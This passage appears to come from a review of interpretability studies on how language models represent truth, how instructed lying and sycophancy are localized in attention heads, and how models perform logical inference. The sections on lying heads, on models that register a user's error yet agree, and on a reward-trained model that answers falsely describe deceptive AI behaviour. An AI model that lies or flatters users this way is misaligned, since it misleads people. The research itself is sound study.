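| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4% | 60.1 → 59.5% | 50.8 → 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3% | 70.2 → 62.4% | 61.3 → 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0% | 63.4 → 52.1% | 45.2 → 44.7% |
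| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4% | 59.1 → 49.9% | 58.7 → 55.7% |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero hardly changed TruthfulQA accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons encode truthfulness in general, because setting them to zero also made most models worse on the two tests not used to select them.

The results fit at least as well with the explanation that these neurons help the model express any choice as a letter, whether or not the choice is true. Four of the six models ended up within one point of 50% on TruthfulQA, the score expected from guessing. A model would score about 50% if it had lost track of which option is true, but also if it could no longer connect its chosen option to the right letter. The random order of the options rules out neurons that simply favour "A", but not neurons that help with answering by letter in general.

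The clearest sign that suppressing "truth neurons" may damage more than truthfulness comes from OLMo-2-7B. The model was already close to guessing on TruthfulQA, so it had almost no accuracy to lose there. But suppressing its 655 "truth neurons" lowered its MMLU accuracy by 22.7 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues report that suppressing too many neurons damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so they set the selection threshold by hand for each model.

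All three tests score the model on choosing the right option, so none of them separates truthfulness from the general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. A more informative test would suppress the neurons on questions with the same format but no true or false answers, such as which of two words is longer in a made-up language. If accuracy fell there too, the neurons would not be specific to truth. The random neurons are a weaker control, because Li and colleagues did not choose them for their influence on the answer.

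### The question-anchored and answer-anchored pathways

In the experiments on heads and neurons, the researchers supplied the statements and options, but a model may also represent internally whether an answer it wrote itself is right. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes to detect this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then investigated where the probes' information came from. In their example, the model is asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and answers with a sentence about Columbia.

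They first used gradients to estimate how much a probe depends on information that flows from the key words of the question to the answer. The estimates formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, which suggested two kinds of case.

They sorted the examples with attention knockout, which stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words ("capital" and "South Carolina") in every layer up to the probe. They called an example question-anchored if the knockout changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Because this sorting guarantees that the knockout affects question-anchored examples more, the evidence for two pathways has to come from other tests.

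In one test, Luo and colleagues took questions with correct answers and replaced each question's subject with one from another question, which would normally make the answer wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones. Replacing random tokens had a smaller effect in both groups. In another test, they ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored examples and barely moved for answer-anchored ones.

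The tests may agree partly because some examples lie close to the probe's dividing line and would change sides under almost any disturbance. That can't be the whole explanation, because blocking random words of the question had little effect in either group.

It is less clear what the answer-anchored signal consists of. The model's answer about Columbia also mentions the South Carolina State House, so it contains both the subject and the attribute, and a model could compare them without seeing the question. Other answers contain only a name, and for those the probe may rely on cues such as an unusual name or vague wording. The tests don't show whether the signal comes from such cues or from comparing the subject with the attribute, and only the comparison would resemble a check of the fact.

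Question-anchored answers were right more often, and in PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects, they tended to be about the better-known ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use the question when they know the fact and rely on the answer when they don't. This would fit the comparison Ravfogel and colleagues propose, because a model that never learned the capital of South Carolina has no expected attribute to compare with "Columbia".

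A simpler explanation for the difference in accuracy may be that blocking the question mostly pushes the probe towards "wrong". The probe's classification would then change mainly for answers it had classified as right, which are more often correct anyway. The same bias could explain the difference in popularity, since models know more about famous subjects. Comparing the two groups only among answers with the same initial classification would show whether this explanation is correct.

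A probe could also predict from the model's normal activations which group an example belonged to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models reported. This shows only that the activations contain the information, although Luo and colleagues call it self-awareness. The prediction also helped detect wrong answers. In Llama-3-8B, a single probe had an AUROC of 0.89 on PopQA and 0.70 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Two probes, one trained on each group and weighted by this prediction, reached 0.92 and 0.75. Two ordinary probes combined in the same way reached 0.89 and 0.71, so most of the improvement came from training a separate probe for each group.

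## Does the truth signal control what the model says?

A model can give a wrong answer even though its activations mark the answer as wrong. One explanation is that the model detects the error and then overrides it. If so, the error signal must be present on the prompts where the model answers falsely, and something later in the network must outweigh it. Researchers have looked for both using misleading examples, instructions to lie, and mistaken users.

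### Correct answers in the middle layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples before a classification question. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. The models tended to adopt the wrong labels. The researchers used the logit lens to read the models' answers after each layer.

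In GPT-J, prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong labels produced similar accuracy up to about layer 13, then diverged. With wrong labels, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets, and setting all layers after the 16th to zero raised this to 47.7%. With right labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Zeroing just the late attention heads helped almost as much as zeroing the whole layers, while zeroing just the late MLPs barely helped.

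Some of these late heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong labels by 38.9% on average. The pattern was weaker in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, where zeroing the late heads did not improve accuracy.

"Override" may be too strong a word for this. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the middle layers don't yet encode whether the examples are correct. If so, the examples haven't yet influenced the answer at those layers, and the model need not have represented the examples as wrong. A consistent swap could also count as a new labelling rule, which the model would be right to follow.

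### Heads that matter for instructed lying

An instruction to lie gives a clearer case. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked Llama-2-70B-chat whether easy statements were true or false. The model could answer correctly more than 95% of the time when instructed to be honest, but less than 5% of the time under the best instructions to lie. To score that far below 50%, a model must use information about which statements are true.

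Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads when the model was told to be honest, then tested them when it was told to lie. Many probes from layers up to about 23 transferred well, but some from later layers were right only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. Alternatively, the later probes may only detect whether the model is about to output "True" or "False", and the original truth signal could survive elsewhere.

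Activation patching pointed to the same layers. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Using 50 science statements, the researchers then identified 46 heads in these layers, 0.9% of the model's total, that affected the result. Patching only these heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science statements. With the original lying instruction and answer opening, accuracy on some topics stayed below 50%, but changing both gave 89 to 99% on six topics.

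Huan and colleagues found that even fewer heads mattered in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected heads one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced lying most. After they set 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero, the model gave wrong answers about as rarely as when it wasn't told to lie.

They also traced how the instruction to lie reaches the answer through the chat template tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens attend to the question's subject around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The final token then reads from them around layer 13. Blocking these routes disrupted lying.

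Both experiments are good evidence about where an instruction to lie takes effect, but neither shows that a truth signal controlled the answer once the heads were changed. The 46 heads could carry the model's estimate of the truth, the instruction, or the finished answer, and patching them would restore honest answers in any of these cases. Some of the 12 heads may carry the word "lie" to where the model forms its answer. Without them, the model would answer as if nobody had asked it to lie.

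### Shared heads for disagreeing and for judging

When a user is mistaken, the prompt contains no instruction to lie. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how strongly models favoured the right answer and the user's wrong answer at each layer. Their preference shifted towards the user's answer around layers 16 to 19. But when the prompt included the user's opinion, the models never strongly preferred the right answer, so there was little preference to override. A signal that the user is wrong could still exist in a form other than a preference for particular answers.

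Pandey searched for such a signal in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The sycophancy prompts stated an answer to a trivia question as the user's belief and asked, "Am I correct?" The comparison prompts asked whether statements about other facts were true or false. Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", although the model only has to judge the statement. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last token depends on whether the stated answer is right:

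$$w = \lVert (\bar v_{\text{wrong}} - \bar v_{\text{right}})\, W_O \rVert$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average vector the head has gathered from earlier tokens, before the output matrix $W_O$. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task. Unrelated rankings would share about one head. The overlap ranged from 40% of the heads in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. A comparison task that did not involve correctness shared only 5 of 15 heads with sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B.

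Path patching gave similar results for individual connections. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other. The correlations stayed above 0.97 when Pandey added instructed lying, and they were at least 0.988 in Phi-4.

Pandey then set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user, not what it knows, and that models detect the user's error but agree anyway.

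The table compares this result with other interventions. The "sycophancy direction" is the average activation when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right.

| Model | Intervention | Change in agreement with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared heads set to zero | +53 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Shared heads set to zero | −61 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Shared heads set to their average | +3.5 points (not significant) |
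| Llama-3.3-70B | Shared heads set to their average | +3 points (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-27B | Sycophancy direction removed | +89.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Sycophancy direction removed | +10.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sycophancy direction removed | +27 points |

### Does the model register the error and agree anyway?

The rise in agreement from 28% to 81% comes from prompts on which Gemma-2-2B had disagreed with the user, so the heads evidently helped it disagree. The override explanation concerns the 28% of prompts on which the model agreed even with the heads intact. Setting the heads to zero can't show whether they had detected the error in those cases.

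The unchanged accuracy also casts doubt on the idea that these heads detect false statements. If the model relied on them to judge whether a statement is true, removing them should make its judgements worse. They may instead turn a judgement made elsewhere in the model into disagreement with the user. The direction shared by the two tasks in Gemma is consistent with this, since one end promotes words such as "none" and "neither" and the other promotes "yes" and "agreed".

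The Qwen3-8B results don't show whether accuracy survives removing the shared heads, because the model scored 50% on the true-or-false questions both before and after, the same as guessing. Its agreement with mistaken users fell when Pandey removed the heads. Pandey attributes differences in whether agreement rises or falls to the models' different starting points. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every mistaken user, so its agreement couldn't rise, but that alone doesn't explain why it fell by 61 points.

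The same model nevertheless provides some of the best evidence that a model can register an error and still agree. It agreed with every mistaken user, even though its activations contained information about the error. Pandey trained a probe on those activations to separate wrong user beliefs from right ones, and the probe then separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85.

In the two 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads with their averages had no significant effect, so Pandey did not show that these heads are necessary there. Pandey attributes this to redundant routes in larger models, which is plausible given earlier work on self-repair. Copying in the heads' activations from prompts with the right answer restored about 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This was clearly more than random heads restored, but it means the heads are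 only weakly sufficient.

The overlap also depends on how one ranks the heads. When Pandey ranked them by activation patching, the two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks had appeared to share 21 of 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B when the heads were ranked by how much their outputs changed.

Many of the same heads also ranked highly when models agreed or disagreed with opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", which are neither true nor false. But the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with absolute cosines below 0.14. Pandey uses this as an example of tasks that share heads but not a direction, though these could also be general-purpose heads for evaluating claims.

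The separation between opinions and facts may vary by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B-IT has a more unified representation of the two kinds of sycophancy than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary cosine similarity can also make directions look more separate than they are, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes.

The best evidence for control comes from removing the sycophancy direction. This erases much of the model's distinction between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right, and it made Gemma-2-27B agree with every mistaken user. But removing the direction found using true and false statements lowered sycophancy in Mistral-7B by 14%. If the model used that direction to detect the user's error, sycophancy should have risen.

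The work is a single-author preprint from April 2026. It gives fairly strong evidence that similar heads respond to errors in both tasks, but much weaker evidence that sycophantic models generally register the error and then override it.

### A readable signal that restores no answers

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested reading and control together in Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on mostly Italian and English text. They put 25 falsehoods into five kinds of Italian prompt. When a question took the falsehood for granted, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for only one to four.

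The researchers scored tokens with a Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how later layers transform the activations. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the true name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens somewhere in layers 19 to 29. The researchers call these answers suppressed. But the words "capital of France" could raise the score of "Paris" through ordinary recall, so a high score doesn't show that the model detected the mismatch with "London".

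They then removed single directions from these layers while the model wrote its answer:

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False name, such as "London" | 11 | 22 |
| True name, such as "Paris" | 0 | 12 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about other facts to tell false premises from true ones. It was 77% accurate at layer 10. Davide and Collovà conclude that a model can carry a linearly readable signal that does not causally control what it writes.

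The experiment probably understates the signal's influence. The researchers removed the probe's direction from layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate, instead of from around layer 10. A direction from logistic regression can also have little effect even when one from a difference of averages has a large effect, as Marks and Tegmark found.

Zero restored answers is also what one would expect if the model did use the signal. If the direction marks the premise as false, removing it should make a correction less likely. Removing the direction from the 96 prompts on which Minerva had not accepted the falsehood would show whether the model depends on this signal to reject falsehoods.

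The 11 corrections are easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence about truth. Removing the direction for a name makes it hard for the model to write that name. When the researchers removed the true name's direction from 116 correct answers, the name disappeared from 99 of them. Blocking "London" may therefore lead the model to write its next candidate, "Paris", without any signal that "London" was false. Eighteen of the 25 cases also came from one kind of prompt, and the intervention made three answers worse.

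### When reading and control coincide

The signal a probe detects may only partly overlap with what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse features. They listed the features most aligned with the probe and the features to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

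When the model was instructed to deceive, removing the shared features reversed up to 27% of its answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the output, which gave those features some advantage in this test. But they also selected features using only the probe's weights and how active each feature was. Removing the top 16 of these reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe. Part of the difference between reading the truth signal and controlling the answers therefore comes from features that the probe weights heavily but that are rarely active.

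Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answers but did not make them more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". The features apparently make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct.

Some experiments that found no control are inconclusive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined a model that, because of reward training, answered falsely on every test prompt involving a "rival". A linear map could recover the truth perfectly, but steering along the fitted direction produced no truthful answers. The steering changes were small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of the residual stream vector, and because the model already gave no truthful answers, the test could detect only an increase.

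Training experiments are more informative because behaviour can change while the readable signal stays almost the same. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts separated true from false statements about equally well before and after the model's training (AUROC 0.844 and 0.836). Something other than the strength of this signal must explain most of the change in behaviour.

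A direction that tracks truth most clearly also controls the model's answer when that answer is a judgment of whether a statement is true, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, and when the direction comes from the layers and prompts where the model forms that judgment. Removing the sycophancy direction also meets these conditions, because the answer to "Am I correct?" is such a judgment. When the model has to supply a fact instead, it needs both a signal that its first answer is wrong and a competing answer. This may be why blocking a false name in Minerva sometimes brought out the true one.

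## How do models carry out logical inference?

To infer C from "A implies C" and "A is true", a model has to find both statements in the prompt and combine them. Researchers have traced how models do this in short problems about letters, and then in syllogisms about real things, where information learned in training can interfere.

### Four families of heads

The example from *A Implies B* has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. After a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof that begins "A is true", so it must select the right rule and fact before writing the first letter. If the question is about E instead, the proof should begin with "D". The experiments therefore measure how much more likely the model is to write "A" than "D" as the first letter, and patch activations between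 the two versions of the prompt.

In Gemma-2-9B, this identified 13 attention heads in four families:

1. Locating heads work at the "C" in the question and attend to the "C" in the rules. The main one places over 85% of its attention there, which brings information about the right rule to the question.
2. Moving heads work at the final colon, where the model is about to answer. They attend to the "C" in the question and collect what the locating heads left there.
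3. Fact-processing heads also work at the colon. The main one places about 60% of its attention on the sentence "A is true".
4. Decision heads attend to the letter "A" itself, with about 80% of the main head's attention, and the model writes "A".

More targeted patching supports these roles, which attention patterns alone would support only weakly. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector at its own position with a key vector at each earlier position. The researchers reversed the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and copied only the keys of the rules section into the original run. Doing this for the locating heads gave them the wrong position for C's rule, and it reduced the preference for "A" more than doing it for any other heads.

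In Mistral-7B, which has the same four families of attention heads, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B so that the proof should begin with "B". Copying the keys shared by the main fact-processing heads from the swapped prompt moved the model about 34% of the way to "B". Copying the decision heads' keys had little effect, but copying one decision head's queries moved the model 28% of the way. The decision heads apparently rely on what the fact-processing heads have gathered rather than reading the truth values themselves.

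### Is the circuit enough?

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers asked about C but fixed every head outside the circuit at the value it had when the question was about E. A score of 1 means the model prefers "A" as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it prefers "D" just as strongly. They then removed one family at a time from the circuit by fixing its heads in the same way.

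| Heads free to respond to the question about C | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Without the locating heads, both models answer about E although the prompt asks about C. Without the fact-processing heads, Gemma barely favors either letter. Each family is therefore necessary within the circuit. The full model might still answer correctly without one of them, because this test also holds fixed any backup heads that could take over.

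The test also leaves much of the model's computation outside the circuit. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the model keeps all its earlier processing of the rules and facts, and the MLP layers run freely throughout. The 13 heads explain how Gemma uses the question to select a rule and a fact, but not how it represents "implies".

These findings also don't show that the model uses the meaning of "or". To make the task easier, the researchers gave the two smaller models only rules of the form "A or B implies C". When A or B is true, a model can always start its answer correctly by naming a true one. With an "and" rule, if one of them is false, the model would have to name the false one to show that C doesn't follow. Gemma-2-27B handled both kinds of rule, and it has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". When the researchers replaced these heads' activations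 with those from a prompt containing the other word, the answer shifted substantially. This is better evidence of logical processing, although the analysis of the 27B model is only partial.

Most of the computation in the pretrained models begins after they read the question. Small three-layer transformers trained only on this task start earlier, and a probe can read part of the answer from their second layer. These small models are nearly always right, but their components mix several steps together. The task therefore doesn't require the four separate families.

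### Stages across layers

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that holds across more kinds of logic. Their problems cover 11 rules, such as De Morgan's laws, and take one or two steps. A one-step prompt might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and end with "C is", so the model has to answer "True" immediately. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

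The activations at one part of the prompt were replaced with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the definition of C in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts.

Part of this order follows from how transformers work. Information has to move out of the facts before it can reach the end of the prompt. The model produces its answer at the end of the question, so changes to late layers there will affect the answer whatever the model computes. Swapping the order of the facts and the definition doesn't test this, because the question came last in both versions.

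The facts sometimes still matter in late layers, and they matter more for harder rules. The correlation between a rule's difficulty and the effect of restoring the facts in late layers averaged 0.45. The models seem to use the facts again when a problem is difficult, much as Gemma's fact-processing heads do after the question.

The two accounts are compatible, even though the circuit in *A Implies B* starts from the question and Chen and colleagues' stages start from the facts. The stages describe which part of the prompt the model still needs at each depth, and the four families describe what the heads do after the model reaches the question. The tasks also differ. With only one definition, the model can start working out C before it reaches the question, but with two unrelated rules, which one it needs depends on the question.

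Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads by role. Fact-retrieval heads attend back to the words "True" and "False", transmission heads gather information within one part of the prompt, and splitting heads attend to the commas between parts. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the right answer's lead in probability by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads with no assigned role changed it by 0.04. Ablation distinguished the roles less clearly in the other model families. In Llama, ablating eight heads with the same role lowered accuracy from 60% to 55% at worst, and ablating more changed little. In Mistral, ablating random heads also hurt performance.

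The analysis includes only problems that a model solved in both the original and the altered version, so it doesn't cover how reasoning fails. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models solved both versions in about 76% of pairs, compared with 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model that guessed "True" or "False" at random would get both right in 25% of pairs. Some of Llama's and Mistral's correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses.

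### Choosing the next step of a written proof

Chen and colleagues studied answers that models had to give immediately, while Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied proofs that models write out. Their prompts contain 8 to 18 rules and facts, along with solved examples in symbolic notation. Each step of a proof names one or two premises, the rule that applies to them, and the new fact that follows.

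In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, most of the uncertainty about the next token came from three choices: which premise to use, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply. The other tokens were mostly notation or followed directly from these choices.

To find the attention heads behind each choice, the researchers altered the part of the prompt that determined it. For example, they changed a rule's condition so that the rule no longer applied, and then restored individual heads. In all four models, the heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

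The researchers also changed the search strategy in the solved examples. A breadth-first proof uses the facts already available before following up new ones, while a depth-first proof follows each new fact as far as it leads. Some heads carried information about the strategy from the examples to the point where the model chose the next premise, so the model had picked up the strategy as well as the notation.

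Nguyen and colleagues then set the heads for all three choices, about 3% of each model's heads, to zero. The share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Removing the same number of random heads caused a much smaller drop. On ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two existing sets of deduction problems, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% and 29.2%, below the roughly 50% and 33% expected from guessing. The model still produced text in the format of a proof, but the steps were wrong.

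These heads are important for the task, but they may not be specific to deduction. Removing all of them also lowered accuracy on MMLU's general exam questions more than removing random heads did, which suggests that other kinds of tasks also depend on them. Many of them may just look up entries in a long, structured prompt. A task that used the same notation but only required finding a listed item would help to separate lookup from deduction.

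### Suppressing the middle term

A syllogism links two terms through a third, the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the middle term is B and the correct completion is "C". In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) worked out how GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, completes such prompts. They measured the logit difference between "C" and "B".

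Some early heads first promote the wrong answer, "B", because "B" followed "A are" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect at the second "B" that the letter is a repeat. At the position of "C", head 10 in layer 11 then attends to the "B" just before it and writes a vector that makes "B" less likely. Later heads carry this information to the end of the prompt and copy "C" there, so "C" becomes more likely than "B".

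When Kim and colleagues ablated everything except the circuit's heads, the model's performance on letters recovered fully. It also recovered with numbers instead of letters, or with "Each ... is" instead of "All ... are". They describe the mechanism as error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results don't show whether the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. Suppressing a repeated term can also lead to an invalid conclusion. For example, in "All dogs are animals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all animals are", suppressing the repeated term "dogs" leaves "mammals", which makes the conclusion false.

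GPT-2 medium chose the right term over the middle term at least 60% of the time in only four of the valid forms. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient in these four forms, none of which contains a negation. Accuracy was lowest, at 4 to 9%, in three forms whose premises both end in B, such as "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are". The only other form of this kind reached 24%. The proposed mechanism would explain these low scores, because "C" comes before the second "B" in these forms. A head at "C" can't attend to a later token, so it can't use the repeat to suppress "B". But the four forms whose premises both end in B also have negative conclusions, which may be why the model fails on them.

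Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in the other sizes of GPT-2, in the larger Pythia models they tested, and in Llama-3.2-1B. Two small Qwen2.5 models also suppress the middle term, but at the last token of the prompt. Models with this pattern can still answer incorrectly. Pythia-1B shows it but was only 30% accurate with letters, while the smaller Pythia-410M was 99% accurate.

### Copying and reversing a truth value

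*From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms* (Saraipour and Zhang, 2025) studies an even simpler problem in GPT-2 small. A prompt states that statement A is true and that statement B matches it, and the model has to complete "Statement B is". A few late attention heads attend to the word "true" and copy it. According to the introduction, three heads keep 90% of the model's performance on this task, while the abstract gives a circuit of five heads that keeps over 90%. The prompt contains only one truth value, so a model could ignore "matches" and still answer correctly by copying that value.

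The researchers therefore also used prompts in which the two statements are opposites. If A is true, the answer is now "false", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. Five heads and four MLP layers recovered about 85% of the model's performance. The heads attend to "true" but make it less likely, and the MLP layers then raise the scores of both truth values. McDougall and colleagues had already linked one of the five heads, head 7 in layer 10, to suppressing copied words.

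This looks like negation, but it works less well when the prompt contains "false", which the model often repeats instead of answering "true". Saraipour and Zhang also found that earlier heads had little influence on either group of heads, so it is unclear how the model tells "matches" from "opposites", which is the part of the problem that requires logic.

### When the conclusion is hard to believe

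Letters have no associations that could make one conclusion more believable than another. Kim and colleagues therefore filled the same template with real words to test whether the circuit still works when such associations are present. Some premises were true, as in the syllogism that all men are humans, all humans are mortal, and therefore all men are mortal. Others were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The valid completion is "blond", but "people" would make a true sentence.

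Ablating the circuit hurt performance on both sets. Keeping only the circuit restored most of the performance with true premises but not with false ones. In another test, the researchers replaced the subject, such as "men", with a different one, which shouldn't affect whether "mortal" or "humans" is the better completion. The change had no average effect on the logit difference with letters but lowered it by 0.66 with words, although the effect with words varied widely between examples.

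Kim and colleagues conclude that additional attention heads bring world knowledge into the syllogism and interfere with the circuit. The evidence for these heads is indirect. The ablations show that something outside the circuit matters when the premises are false, and changing the subject shows that word associations affect the answer, but neither test identifies which heads are responsible. Larger models may be more affected, since GPT-2 XL, the largest in the family, was more accurate than the next-largest model with real words but less accurate with letters.

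### Validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the same kind of interference in the activations of ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge syllogisms instead of completing them, and their 1,280 arguments included invalid ones. To measure how far believable conclusions influence the judgement, they defined a content effect from the accuracy $A$ on four groups of arguments:

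$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\right]$$

A value of 0 means that plausibility has no net influence on the judgement, and 1 means that plausibility fully determines it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.35 when it answered immediately, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.21.

They then found a validity direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on arguments it called valid and on those it called invalid. They found a plausibility direction the same way, using statements the model called true or false. In the late layers, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64 in these two models. The validity direction's cosine with two control directions, one for harmless requests and one for which of two terms is more general, stayed between −0.17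 and 0.13.

In the steering test, adding or subtracting the validity direction in late layers reversed almost all of a model's judgements of validity. The plausibility direction also reversed many of them, and the validity direction reversed many judgements of whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the two directions overlapped more.

Bertolazzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models conflate the two concepts. But the overlap may partly come from the similarity of the answer words, because "valid" and "true" are close in meaning and the activations come from the last token before the answer, in layers where the output word is largely determined. Repeating the test with arbitrary labels, such as "X" and "Y", would show how much the choice of answer words contributes to the overlap.

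The other problem is that the directions are computed from the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-32B called invalid arguments valid much more often when their conclusions were plausible, so the arguments it called valid included more plausible conclusions. This pushes the validity direction towards plausibility even if the model represents the two concepts separately. A model with a stronger content effect would show a larger overlap for this reason alone. Balancing the "valid" and "invalid" groups for plausibility before averaging would remove this bias.

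The researchers also tried to correct the content effect by steering. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations during the validity task. At the best layer, this reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.35 to 0.07. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the correction must have introduced almost as many errors as it removed. Qwen3-14B's reported accuracy after steering, 96.70%, is identical to its accuracy with written reasoning, so the steering figure may be a mistake.

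### Long proofs, ordinary wording and written reasoning

Apart from the written proofs, these problems need only one or two steps of inference. A model that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and in Gemma-2-9B the heads that select one rule and one fact already span layers 19 to 30. A long proof would probably need some of these steps several times. Writing the proof out lets the model repeat them, as it does for chained facts. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their locating and decision heads later in their short proofs, but no one has yet traced this over a long chain.

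Most of the problems also use single letters in fixed templates. People usually leave some premises unstated and use different words for the same thing, so a head that matches one "C" to another may not be enough to follow their arguments. The heads that Nguyen and colleagues found remained important on two other sets of problems, but the proofs there used the same symbolic notation.

Models may carry out inference differently when they reason in ordinary language. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let the models reason in writing before judging an argument, the content effect fell to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. Across their models, however, the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions did not change significantly, so the overlap alone is not enough to cause the content effect. The written steps may give the model a better basis for its judgement than plausibility,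 but Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the last token before the judgement, not how the steps produced the judgement.

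## Do recall, reasoning and language use separate components?

The circuits for recall and inference look different, but researchers mostly found them in separate experiments on different models. To find out whether two abilities depend on separate components, researchers have to test both in the same model with the same method. Studies that do this have reached conclusions ranging from extensive sharing of components to clear separation.

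### Three measures of separation

The simplest measure is overlap. Researchers identify the components that matter for task A and those that matter for task B, then divide the number in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A \cup C_B|}$$

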